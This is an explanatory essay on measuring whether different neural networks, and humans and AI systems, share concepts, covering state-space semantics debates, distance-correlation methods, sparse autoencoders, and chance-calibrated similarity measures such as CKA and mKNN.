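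Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes a face-recognition network that Churchland used as an illustration in 1996. The network took in photographs as 64-by-64 grids and had 256 hidden units. Its training set had 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 of scenes without a face. After training, it identified the same people in new photographs 98% of the time. In the space of hidden-layer activations, faces occupied one region and everything else another, and the face region contained separate regions for male and female faces. Churchland took the average of the points in a region as that category's prototype. On his account, the distance between two prototypes reflects how different the categories are, and a point far from its prototype represents an atypical member of the category.

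Psychologists had already used spaces of this kind to model how people judge similarity. The view also fits some experimental results, such as the finding that people recognise a word faster just after reading a related one. But Fodor and Lepore wrote that most of the psychologists who tried semantic spaces eventually concluded that "there isn't any question to which they are the answer".

### The same-dimensions challenge

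In Churchland's early examples, each dimension stood for a property. In a space for colours, one axis might stand for the amount of short-wavelength light and another for the amount of long-wavelength light. Two people's concepts of orange would then be similar if they lay close together in the same space.

Fodor and Lepore asked in 1992 what makes two people's spaces the same. They answered that the spaces would at least need the same dimensions, and since the dimensions stand for properties, each dimension in one space would have to mean the same as a dimension in the other. They called this "the old semantic identity problem back again" (quoted in Laakso and Cottrell 1998, *How Can I Know What You Think?*). Churchland had set out to explain similarity of content without first assuming that any contents were identical, but his explanation seemed to need dimensions with identical contents.

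Choosing the axes is also a problem within a single mind. In a space for faces, closeness predicts which faces look alike only if the axes are properties such as nose width. The predictions fail if one axis is the person's weight instead. It is also unclear why apples should have a place in a space of colours when red could have a place in a space of fruits.

The axes also need a source of meaning. If the concept of an apple gets its content from its position on the axis for redness, the axis cannot get its content from apples. Locating the axes in a second space would raise the same question about that space's axes. Churchland could say that an axis means redness because red things cause activity along it, but Fodor and Lepore ask why the concept of a dog should not then get its content directly from dogs. They suspect him of assuming that all the axes are sensory, which would solve the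 problem but require an implausible theory of concepts. The theory would be especially implausible for the concept of harm, because breaking a confidence can harm someone without producing anything to see or hear.

### Correlating the distances

Aarre Laakso, a philosopher, and Garrison Cottrell, a computer scientist, accepted that in state-space semantics a concept's content depends on its relations to other concepts, but held that it is still possible to tell whether two spaces contain similar relations. They proposed that two points in different spaces represent the same thing if each has the same distance relations to the other points in its own space. An investigator can check this without knowing what any axis represents.

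Researchers could already draw the points of a network as a tree, with the closest pairs joined first. A tree for NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, had the hard "c" next to "k" and the vowels on a different branch from the consonants. But two trees can only be compared by eye, and Laakso and Cottrell wanted a number. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Present the same *m* inputs to both networks.
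2. Record the activation of the hidden units for each input, which gives *m* points in each network's state space.
3. In each network, compute the straight-line distance between every pair of points. Each of the *m* points pairs with *m* − 1 others, and counting each pair once gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances.
4. Compute the correlation between the two lists of distances.

The distance in step 3 is Pythagoras's theorem extended to any number of units. The differences between the two patterns, unit by unit, are squared and added, and the distance is the square root of the total. If *a* and *b* are the distances for the same pair in the two networks, and *ā* and *b̄* are the averages of the two lists, the correlation is

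*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*b* − *b̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*b* − *b̄*)²]

where each sum runs over all the pairs. It is 1 when the distances in one network rise in exact step with those in the other, around 0 when knowing one list is no help in predicting the other, and negative when pairs that are close in one network tend to be far apart in the other.

Several differences between networks have no effect on the score. Shifting all the points by the same amount (translation), turning the whole arrangement (rotation) or replacing it with its mirror image (reflection) leaves every distance unchanged. Doubling the scale doubles every distance, but multiplying all the distances by the same positive number, or adding a fixed amount to each, does not change the correlation. Two shapes can therefore get a perfect score without being exactly alike. The networks may also have different numbers of units,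 since step 3 reduces each pair of patterns, whatever their length, to a single distance. The measure is designed to disregard these differences because training usually starts from random connection strengths, so the role each hidden unit takes on is largely accidental.

The procedure requires a match between the points in one network and the points in the other. Each point is labeled with the input that produced it, so the procedure pairs points that share a label. A later step of the test works without these labels.

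### Four concepts in two systems

Suppose system A has two hidden units and system B has three, and both receive the words "harm", "pain", "help" and "money". The activations in A are harm (0, 0), pain (1, 0), help (0, 4) and money (3, 4). In B they are harm (0, 0, 0), pain (0, 0, 2), help (6, 6, 3) and money (0, 8, 6). The lists look nothing alike, and there is no third unit in A to compare with the third in B. But four words make six pairs in either system:

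| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| harm–pain | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| harm–help | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| harm–money | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| pain–help | 4.12 | 8.54 |
| pain–money | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| help–money | 3.00 | 7.00 |

The average distance is 3.60 in A and 7.58 in B. The numerator of the formula is 20.51 and the denominator is √(10.27 × 42.14), or 20.81, so the correlation is about 0.986. Each distance in B is roughly twice the matching one in A, but this difference in scale doesn't affect the correlation.

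If harm and money swapped places in B, the correlation would fall to about −0.27, so the procedure does not always give a high score. Even with a correlation of 0.986, A and B disagree slightly about where help belongs. It is slightly closer to harm than to pain in A, but closer to pain in B.

A larger test could hide a bigger disagreement. With four concepts, half of the distances involve harm. With 100 concepts, only 99 of the 4,950 distances do, or 2%. Two systems could then score very well overall even if harm were badly misplaced in one of them. A tester who cares about harm should therefore also correlate just the distances from harm, which are the first three rows of the table.

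### The colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell tried the procedure on networks that learned to name colours. They had instrument readings of the light from 627 colour samples, and trained networks to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different sense organs, they prepared the inputs in four ways:

- The "real" encoding gave the network twelve readings from across the visible spectrum, each as a number between 0 and 1.
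- The "binary" encoding wrote the same twelve readings in binary, as 96 zeros and ones.
- The "gaussian" encoding spread each reading over five units as a bump of activity.
- The "sequential" encoding left out the readings and gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit for each digit.

The last of these is more informative than it sounds, because the samples were listed in order of colour. The first 115 were red and the next 120 yellow, so you can tell a good deal about a sample's colour from its number. But the distances are odd. Sample 345 is as close to 245 as 245 is to 244, because each pair differs by one step in one digit.

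In the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units and different random starting connection strengths. They compared the networks over all the samples, which gave 196,251 distances per network. Networks with the same encoding always correlated above 0.87. Networks with different encodings correlated above 0.8 when both encodings were real, binary or gaussian, and somewhat less when one was sequential.

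The agreement across encodings is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the four encodings present the same readings in different notation. Laakso and Cottrell were surprised to find that the inputs themselves already correlated, at nearly 1 between the real and gaussian encodings and about 0.6 between binary and either of those. Only the sequential encoding was almost unrelated to the rest, so it was the only one that worked like a really different sense organ.

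The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using a fuller version of the real encoding with 61 readings and a variant of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task, but those with three to ten learned it. Among these, the distances in the hidden layers of different-sized networks with the same encoding had an average correlation of 0.934. The hidden layers had not simply copied the inputs, since their distances correlated on average only 0.232 with those in the real inputs and 0.333 with those in the sequential inputs. This is good evidence that the number of units matters little when networks receive the same inputs and learn the same task.

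The correlation between the real and sequential encodings was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this to shorter training, since these networks could stop soon after 500 rounds, while the earlier ones could run for up to 10,000. That may well be right, but they didn't report any longer runs that would test it. This correlation is the lowest in the paper and the most relevant to comparing humans with AI systems, because it comes from networks that learned the same five categories through genuinely different sensory encodings.

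All the networks had also learned from the same answers. If training draws the samples of each colour into a tight cluster, the distances within clusters are all small, and most of the other distances repeat the ten distances between clusters. So 196,251 distances may contain little more information than eleven would. Two networks that agreed only on the categories would still get a positive score, which is one reason the test needs a correction for chance.

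Townsend later tried the method on a much wider range of small networks. Networks that learned to categorise colours arranged them consistently, and in a way that matched how people judge colours. Networks that learned to categorise faces could arrange them differently from one another, and their arrangements did not always match people's judgements of which faces are similar. Accurate answers did not depend on any one arrangement, so a system at the hospital could match the nurse's answers while arranging the concepts quite differently.

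### Neural dimensions and semantic dimensions

Churchland welcomed the colour networks as "a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore's challenge". He praised Laakso and Cottrell's measure because it can detect similarity despite differences in connections, sensory inputs and the number of neural dimensions. Fodor and Lepore replied that neural dimensions were the wrong sort. A neural dimension is the level of activity of one neuron, whereas a semantic dimension is a property that a thinker takes things to have, such as hardness or closeness to Guadalajara. They had asked how minds with different beliefs can have similar concepts, but Churchland had explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. They found that question interesting, but compared it to asking how a jet and a diesel can both be engines, and thought it had nothing in particular to do with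 meaning.

One of their examples shows what they thought was missing. One person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks, and the geometry doesn't determine how many such differences two concepts of Nebraska can have and still be similar.

In the other example, one person has only three dimensions, for hard and soft, black and white, and heavy and light. A second person has the same three and puts rocks in the same place on each, but also has a dimension for animacy and thinks rocks are much more animate than turtles. The first person's whole space fits inside the second's, yet their concepts of a rock hardly seem similar. They seem less similar still if the second person also has a dimension for abstractness and thinks rocks are about as abstract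 as numbers.

The rocks example is an objection to Churchland's earlier claim that spaces of different sizes are comparable when one contains a figure of the same shape as the other, but not to correlating distances, which uses every dimension a system has. If we make an exact copy of system A from the worked example and add a third unit, with an activation of 5 for harm and 0 for the other three words, the activations on the first two units stay the same. But the distance between harm and pain rises from 1 to 5.10, and the correlation with the original falls from 1 to about 0.32. A dimension that represents rocks as livelier than turtles would also change the distances and lower the correlation.

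Nebraska is harder, for the opposite reason. A belief about Guadalajara is a standard case of collateral information. If it moves Nebraska in one person's space, the measure counts the movement just as it would count the animacy of rocks, because a distance doesn't show whether it comes from the meaning of a word or from an incidental fact. The size of the belief's effect depends on the probes. It may be slight if they are all American states and considerable if half of them are Mexican cities.

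So the choice of probes, rather than a distinction between meaning and belief, determines which differences between two systems count. A tester can choose probes to suit a purpose, such as testing the respects in which goals have to be similar, but two testers with different probes could then get different scores for the same pair of systems and both be right.

Fodor and Lepore also pointed out that even if every thought is a brain state, a match between brain states does not guarantee a match in content, so that step needs an argument. They were right, and the colour networks do not provide one. Laakso and Cottrell took from Churchland the assumption that content consists in relations of distance. Their experiments show that if it does, the contents of two networks can be compared without interpreting any axis. This answers the 1992 challenge as Laakso and Cottrell understood it. But the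 experiments cannot show that the assumption is true, because every network in them is built and scored on it.

### Clusters as bearers of content

The exchange continued with Tiffany's *Semantics San Diego Style* (1999), which appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy* as Fodor and Lepore's rejoinder. Calvo Garzón published a reply to Churchland in 2000. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003) and *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), Shea tried to show why anyone should think that hidden-layer states have content at all.

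Shea begins from the fact that trained networks often give the right answer for inputs they have never received. After training, the points in the hidden layer tend to fall into clusters, and new inputs that the network gets right often land in existing clusters. Shea argues that the best explanation is that each cluster tracks a task-relevant property shared by the old and new inputs. The cluster therefore represents an input that lands in it as having that property, and misrepresents the input if it lacks the property.

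Shea gives the example of a network meant to pick out photographs containing camouflaged tanks. It did well on the first batch and failed badly on the next. In the first batch, all the tank photographs had been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the network had learned to distinguish morning light from afternoon light. Its failure is easily explained if it represented the wrong property. In a more successful case, a network that learned to answer questions about family relationships became sensitive to people's age and nationality, although nobody had supplied these as basic categories.

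If clusters carry content, two networks with different numbers of units can have states with exactly the same content, so there is less need to settle for similarity. Some collateral information also becomes harmless, because a belief that only shifts a point within its cluster doesn't change the content. Shea adds that when later layers respond to differences within a cluster, an investigator has to describe those differences too. The hospital's system, for example, might put restraint and sedation in one cluster but treat them differently in later layers.

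This is the sort of argument that Fodor and Lepore had asked for, but it changes the role of distances. They help to find the clusters, while the content of a cluster depends on what its inputs have in common, so a tester would have to look at the inputs as well as the score. Shea also limits the account to fairly simple systems and grants that it does not extend to conceptual thought, so it does not cover human concepts such as harm. Shea suggests that the clusters in Laakso and Cottrell's networks are probably just rough versions of the five colours the networks were learning to name, so the agreement among the networks was close to what they had been trained to produce.

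### Word vectors

Word-vector models such as Word2vec give a simpler answer to the problem of dimensions. None of their axes stands for a basic meaning, so nobody has to say which meanings are basic. Grindrod and colleagues observe that Fodor and Lepore were imagining axes with labels such as blueness or height. In the simplest word-vector models, an axis records how often a word occurs near another word, such as "paws", which is a fact about a body of text and not a property that the word attributes to anything. The axes in Word2vec can't be interpreted even in that way.

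The procedure also requires choosing the number of dimensions, because two words that are close in one space may be far apart in another with an extra dimension. Grindrod and colleagues treat this number as a setting to adjust by trial. A model with too few dimensions loses some of the vocabulary's structure, while one with too many has dimensions it doesn't use, just as a circle needs two dimensions and gains nothing from a third.

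One way to compare a word across two spaces is to look at its nearest neighbours. A word that keeps the same hundred neighbours probably has much the same meaning in both. Neighbour lists capture *relational structure*, meaning which items lie near which others, and leave out *metric geometry*, the numerical distances that Laakso and Cottrell correlated. For example, Grindrod and colleagues added the Hemingway story to the model they had built from Gertrude Stein's novel. The similarity of "know" to "understand" went from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and the other figures for "know" changed by similarly tiny amounts, but the nine nearest neighbours of "know" stayed in the same order.

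The neighbours of "glass" were less stable. In the novel, which uses the word only twice, they were words like "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade". The story, set in a café, uses it five times, and afterwards the neighbours included "saucer", "waiter" and "table". Grindrod and colleagues say the meaning of "glass" in the model changed from a material to something people drink from, and they count it in the method's favour that it detects this change.

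That is reasonable for "glass". But a text that kept the old sense of the word and only reported that glass had become expensive would also have moved the word, towards words about money. Neighbour lists, like the correlation of distances, do not distinguish changes of meaning from new information. Grindrod and colleagues can accept this because they think meaning does shift a little with use. For someone who agrees with Fodor that learning a price leaves a concept unchanged, the old problem remains. The word-vector reply does establish that a comparison can work without meaningful axes, and this holds for the hidden units of the colour networks as much as for words.

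### Sparse autoencoders and holism

Recent research on large language models may have given meaning back to the axes. Single units in these models seldom respond to one recognisable thing, apparently because the models encode more properties than they have units and so spread each property over many units. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to separate these properties. It learns to reproduce the activations of one layer of the language model through its own hidden layer, which may have millions of units. A penalty during training keeps all but a few of these units inactive at any time. Many of them respond to something recognisable, and researchers call them *features*. One research team found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude. When they held it at a high level, Claude kept talking about the bridge and claimed to be it.

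*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) considers how the features found by sparse auto-encoders affect the holist picture. Perhaps the content of "king" is a mixture of features such as masculine, royal and leader, and does not depend on its closeness to "queen" and "prince". The features would then be semantic dimensions in Fodor and Lepore's sense. Two systems would share the concept of a king only if they had the same features, so a tester would again face the 1992 question of how to establish that two systems have the same dimensions. However, a list of basic features might also provide the line between meaning and mere belief that Quine said nobody could draw.

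Grindrod doubts that features are basic parts of meaning. Adding up to the activations does not make them so. Someone could print every English word on a sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten columns and reuse many of the columns to make other words, without learning anything about what the words mean. People can interpret features, unlike the paper strips, but the interpretations are not what a theory of basic meanings would predict. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four features of a small model were noticeably active. The strongest by far was for "grow" itself, and another was for words ending in "-ing". A random sample from a larger model included features for air conditioning systems, salt and the credentials of pilots.

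Features also depend on the autoencoder. A small one might learn separate features for circle, square, red, blue and green. A larger one can reduce its sparsity penalty by learning combined features, such as red circle and blue square, so that only one has to be active at a time. For the same reason, an autoencoder with a feature for the name "Lily" may learn a feature for women's names other than "Lily" instead of one for all women's names. Newer designs reduce these effects, but Grindrod finds little evidence so far that they produce basic meanings.

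Grindrod concludes that features belong in the network of similarities alongside words, as further items with their own neighbours. This requires the features to be countable. A continuous space always has another direction between any two, but nobody would expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. The conclusion seems right for the autoencoders Grindrod examines, but it rests partly on a small sample of features and could change if better methods revealed a short list of features that different models share.

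Analysts can correlate distances without first settling which features a layer contains. Two analysts who apply autoencoders of different sizes to the same layer may list different features, but the activation patterns and the distances between them are the same. Features could still be useful once analysts have found from the distances that two systems disagree. Grindrod's sample includes a feature for "expressions of strong emotions and pleas for help or boundaries". If the hospital's system put forced sedation far from harm, an analyst could check whether a feature like that was active when the patient said no.

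## Correcting for chance, and what large networks turn out to share

The colour networks had at most ten hidden units, and Laakso and Cottrell compared them over 627 samples. One layer of a large language model can have more than 8,000 units, but researchers often use only about a thousand probes. With so many units and so few probes, some similarity measures give high scores to unrelated systems. Large models also have dozens of layers, and nobody knows in advance which layer in one system corresponds to which in the other. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that both problems had distorted the best-known evidence that large networks are becoming more alike.

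### Three similarity measures

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) works with similarities instead of distances. The tester first shifts each unit's activations so that they average zero over the probe set. The similarity of two probes within a system is then the inner product of their activation patterns, which means multiplying the patterns unit by unit and adding up the results. If *a* and *b* are the similarities of the same pair of probes in systems A and B,

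CKA = Σ*ab* / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

where each sum runs over all the pairs, including each probe paired with itself. The score lies between 0 and 1. Like the correlation of distances, CKA ignores where the whole arrangement sits, how it is turned or reflected, and how large it is.

*Procrustes distance* gets its name from the bandit in Greek myth who made his guests fit the bed. The tester centres both arrangements on the same point, turns or reflects one until its points lie as close as possible to the matching points of the other, and measures the gap that remains:

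*d* = the smallest value of √Σ|*x* − *Qy*|² over all rotations and reflections *Q*

where *x* and *y* are the positions of the same probe in A and B. Dividing *d* by the size of B's arrangement, √Σ|*y*|², and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. Unlike CKA, this score depends on scale unless the tester rescales the arrangements first. An arrangement compared with a copy of itself at twice the size gets only 0.5.

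*Mutual nearest neighbours* (mKNN) uses only the information about which probes are close. For each probe, the tester lists its *k* nearest neighbours in A and its *k* nearest in B, counts the probes that appear on both lists, and divides by *k*. The score is the average over all *n* probes:

mKNN = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*

where *N*_A(*i*) is the set of probe *i*'s neighbours in A. This measure ignores the order of the neighbours within a list, their distances, and the arrangement of everything outside the list.

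Two measures can therefore give very different scores for the same pair of systems. Suppose six words lie on a line in system A, with "harm" at 0, "injury" at 1, "help" at 10, "care" at 11, "money" at 100 and "price" at 101. System B is the same except that "help" and "care" have swapped places with "money" and "price". With *k* = 1, every word has the same nearest neighbour in both systems, so mKNN is 1. But CKA is 0.11, because the pair of words far from the rest is different in each system.

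CKA can also be high when mKNN is low. Suppose that 1,024 probes form the same two tight, widely separated clusters of 512 in both systems, but each system arranges the probes within each cluster at random. CKA will be close to 1, because nearly all the variation is between the clusters. With ten neighbours, mKNN will be about 0.02.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the two measures disagreed on real models. CKA was consistently higher among three models that read text only from left to right than between any of them and FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. mKNN did not separate the two groups. Both results could be correct, since the models may differ in how they arrange inputs overall without differing as much in which inputs they place close together.

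### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on one statistical model of reality, meaning that they become more similar as they become more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Under the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and networks trained on them are recovering the world that produces them.

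Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models, using mKNN with ten neighbours on 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested the models on 19 image-classification tasks. Models that did well on many of the tasks tended to arrange the photographs in similar ways, while weaker models varied more.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models. A language model can't take in a photograph, so they used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the image to the vision model and the caption to the language model, and treated the two as the same probe. For each pair of models, they reported the highest score over all pairs of layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images.

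The scores were low, reaching only 0.16 out of a possible 1. On average, fewer than two of a caption's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its image. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a major difference. Poor captions seem to account for some of it, since more detailed captions raised the scores.

They chose mKNN after trying CKA and finding only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argued that CKA was too strict for their purpose because it counts exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The reason is sensible, but they gave it after seeing the weak result. When they gradually widened the neighbourhoods in a measure halfway between CKA and mKNN, the trend became less clear. So even the original evidence was mainly about near neighbours.

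Huh and colleagues proposed three causes. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways of representing things than one that does a single task. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Training tends to favour simple solutions, especially in larger networks, which would stop them from using their extra capacity to develop unusual ones.

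They also gave a mathematical argument for why images and text should lead to the same place. Some networks learn by predicting which observations occur together. In an idealised case, the inner product of two observations in such a network ends up equal, apart from a constant, to

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

which measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. Suppose every event in the world has exactly one image and exactly one description. Two images then occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do, so a network that learns from images and one that learns from text will end up with the same similarities. Colours give some support to this. Huh and colleagues worked out similarities between colours from pixels in photographs and from words in text, and both roughly matched the way people see colours.

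The argument depends on images and descriptions carrying the same information, which they often don't. Huh and colleagues credit a reviewer with the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", a sentence that is hard to convey in a picture. Consent in the hospital raises the same difficulty, because a photograph of a nurse giving an injection may look the same whether or not the patient agreed to it.

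### How width and depth inflate scores

CKA rises with a layer's *width*, or number of units, because it includes each probe's similarity to itself. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random activation patterns lie almost at right angles to one another, so each probe is very similar to itself and hardly similar to any other. Because both systems share this pattern, their CKA score is higher even if they are unrelated. For two unrelated systems with random activations, the score is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *d* is the width of each and *n* is the number of probes. With 1,024 probes, two such systems would score about 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and about 0.89 at a width of 8,192.

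Activations in trained networks are less random than this, but the effect remains. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths on the same 1,024 images. The CKA score needed to beat chance rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88.

The chance level of mKNN does not depend on width. With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, each probe has 1,023 possible neighbours. If the systems are unrelated, each of the ten neighbours in B has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being on A's list, so the expected score is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found a score of 0.16, which is low but about 16 times what unrelated systems would get from a single pair of layers.

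*Depth*, the number of layers, inflates every measure when researchers report only the best match. Comparing a model of 24 layers with one of 32 gives 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 scores will usually be well above the average even if all are due to chance. Gröger and colleagues showed this with artificial models made of pure noise, where the highest CKA score was larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores could rise with capability without any real convergence.

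### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues' correction works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. For two models with many layers, it goes as follows:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the probe labels in one system, using the same shuffle in all its layers. The image of a bridge might now go with the caption for a beetle.
3. Compute the score for every pair of layers again and keep the highest.
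4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 500, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Put the 500 shuffled scores and the real one in order, and take the 476th from the bottom as the threshold. Unrelated systems will exceed it at most 5% of the time.
6. Subtract the threshold from the real score and divide by 1 minus the threshold. If the result is negative, report 0.

A perfect score stays at 1, and any score that chance could easily produce becomes 0. If two models have a CKA of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. An mKNN score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 hardly changes, since 0.14/0.98 is about 0.14.

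The method works because shuffling removes only the correspondence between the systems' probes. Each system keeps its own arrangement, with the same widths, number of layers and clusters. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then choosing the highest result would not be enough, as the noise models confirmed, because choosing the highest would reintroduce the inflation.

An ordinary shuffle can leave uninteresting agreement in the calibrated score. The colour networks had all learned the same five categories, so their agreement about the categories was real and would remain in the score. To find out whether the networks agreed about anything else, a tester could shuffle the samples only within each colour. Gröger and colleagues call for this kind of restricted shuffle when probes come in groups. At the hospital, the tester could shuffle the situations involving refused treatment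 among themselves. A positive result would then mean that the person and the system agreed about more than which situations involved a refusal.

### What survived the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and captions with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which made 204 pairs. For each measure, they worked out how closely the similarity scores followed the language models' capability, before and after calibration:

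| Measure | Correlation with capability before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for width | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs because that measure takes much longer to compute. A correlation of 0.45 suggests some relationship, but the plots show no systematic increase in calibrated CKA scores with model size. The correlations measure how steadily similarity rises, not how much, which may be why Huh and colleagues saw only a weak trend in CKA even though the correlation was 0.86.

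All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both CKA and mKNN. So images and captions have some overall arrangement in common, but the evidence that better models share more of it mostly disappeared. A version of CKA that responds only to distances between very close points gave raw scores near 1, but for most pairs of models these scores were no better than chance.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how near they are. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations among things. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis because identical distances guarantee identical neighbours, but two systems can share all their neighbours and still have quite different distances.

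*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes the negative half of this conclusion. It shows that calibrating the highest score over many layers can remove a real trend, so overall convergence remains an open question. The second row of the table gives this objection some support. That version of CKA already corrects for width, yet it still had a correlation of 0.65 before the shuffling eliminated it. The table can't show whether depth had produced the rest of the trend or the correction removed a real one.

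The positive half has also been disputed, because the neighbour overlap between images and text collapsed when researchers used much larger probe sets. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) took this as a sign that the models share only coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the collapse at least partly to keeping the number of neighbours fixed. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 probes but only 0.01% of 100,000, so matching neighbours in the larger set requires agreement about much finer differences. An mKNN score therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of probes and neighbours.

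### Relational structure and metric geometry

mKNN differs from CKA in two ways at once. It looks only at close neighbours, and it ignores exact distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, pointed out that either difference could explain why one trend survived and the other didn't. They set out to separate relational structure (what connects to what) from metric geometry (the distances), and to measure each both locally and globally.

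They measured global relational structure with a *minimum spanning tree*. If the probes were towns, this would be the shortest road network connecting them all. For 1,024 probes the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both systems' trees, regardless of length. Unrelated systems would share about two links, a score of about 0.002.

You et al. used the same 204 model pairs and calibration. Both mKNN and the overlap of spanning trees were above chance for every pair and generally rose with capability. The two scores were closely correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.968. They concluded that relational structure converges globally as well as locally.

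The evidence for the global part is weaker than the figure suggests. A minimum spanning tree always links each probe to its nearest neighbour, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links are purely local. Two systems with similar neighbour lists will share many of these links automatically. The remaining links join larger groups, but You and colleagues acknowledge that a spanning tree captures only one kind of global structure.

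To test metric geometry, they kept the neighbours and links that both systems shared but gave each less credit if its length differed between the systems. They first divided all the distances in each system by a standard length, so that a difference in overall scale would not count. If one system's distance was then *r* times the other's, with *r* at least 1, the link received a credit of *r*^(−1/τ), where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. The last two columns show how much of the original score remained:

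| τ | Credit for a link 10% longer in one system | Neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test is bound to give lower scores. The scores in the middle row are roughly what we would see if every shared link differed in length by about 10%, which would be good agreement for many purposes. The more informative finding is that scores rose less steeply with capability as the test became stricter, both for neighbours and for spanning trees. A study by You and colleagues found the same pattern with 143 pairs of video and language models, and with a different distance measure that follows the local shape of the data. Better models agree more about what is connected to what, but their agreement about distances improves much less.

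### The consequence for correlating distances

Laakso and Cottrell's correlation also measures metric geometry, but it is less affected by chance than CKA. It leaves out the distance from each point to itself and subtracts the average distance, so the correlation between shuffled systems averages zero whatever their width. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this for *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a close relative that correlates the ranks of the distances. A tester who reports the highest correlation over many layers still needs to calibrate it.

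A bigger problem is that most of the distances the correlation compares are between things that have little to do with each other, like the orange and Bill Gates. With 1,024 probes there are 523,776 distances, and at most 10,240 of them, or about 2%, are between a probe and one of its ten nearest neighbours. Two systems could agree closely about which concepts surround harm and still score poorly because they place unrelated concepts at different distances.

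The correlation could still rise with capability. Gröger and colleagues don't list it among the trends they calculated, and a correlation is less strict than the test of You and colleagues, because it can be high even when one system's distances are a stretched version of the other's. But we shouldn't expect large networks with different training to correlate as highly as the colour networks did.

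The findings also bear on Churchland's view that content depends on position in a state space. If distances fix content, capable networks are coming to share less content than their neighbour lists suggest. Conceptual role, as a pattern of links, seems closer to relational structure than to distance, but the strength of a link can matter too. Two nurses might both count forced sedation as a harm, while one thinks it slightly worse than a missed meal and the other thinks it nearly as bad as a broken hip.

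For the hospital, the tester could reasonably report a calibrated neighbour score and a calibrated correlation of distances, and then look at the individual neighbours of "harm". If the person and the system share nine of its ten neighbours, the score for that word is 0.9, but this is much less reassuring if the missing neighbour is "against his will".

### World models and brain recordings

Two studies from 2026 looked for convergence in other kinds of system, with mixed results. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied *world models*, which predict how a scene will change after an action. Each combined a fixed, ready-made vision network with a predictor trained on the network's output. The predictors all had the same design and were trained on simulated tasks such as navigating a maze or moving a rope.

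Over ten rounds of training, predictors attached to two different vision networks came to share more neighbours with a reference predictor on most of the tasks. Similarity was usually lower among the predictors after one round than among the vision networks, and often rose again by the tenth, so the predictors had not simply inherited it. However, a predictor attached to a ResNet, an older design of vision network, stayed unlike the reference. All the others used transformers, the design behind most current language models. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that architecture limits convergence. The ResNet system's much weaker performance on some tasks may also matter. It solved 26% of the block-pushing problems, compared with 90% for the reference.

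Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, studied 14 models trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Their probe recordings came from six people watching *The Big Bang Theory*. They measured each model's quality by how well they could decode standard EEG features from its activations. Better models were more similar to models from other families, on both mKNN and CKA.

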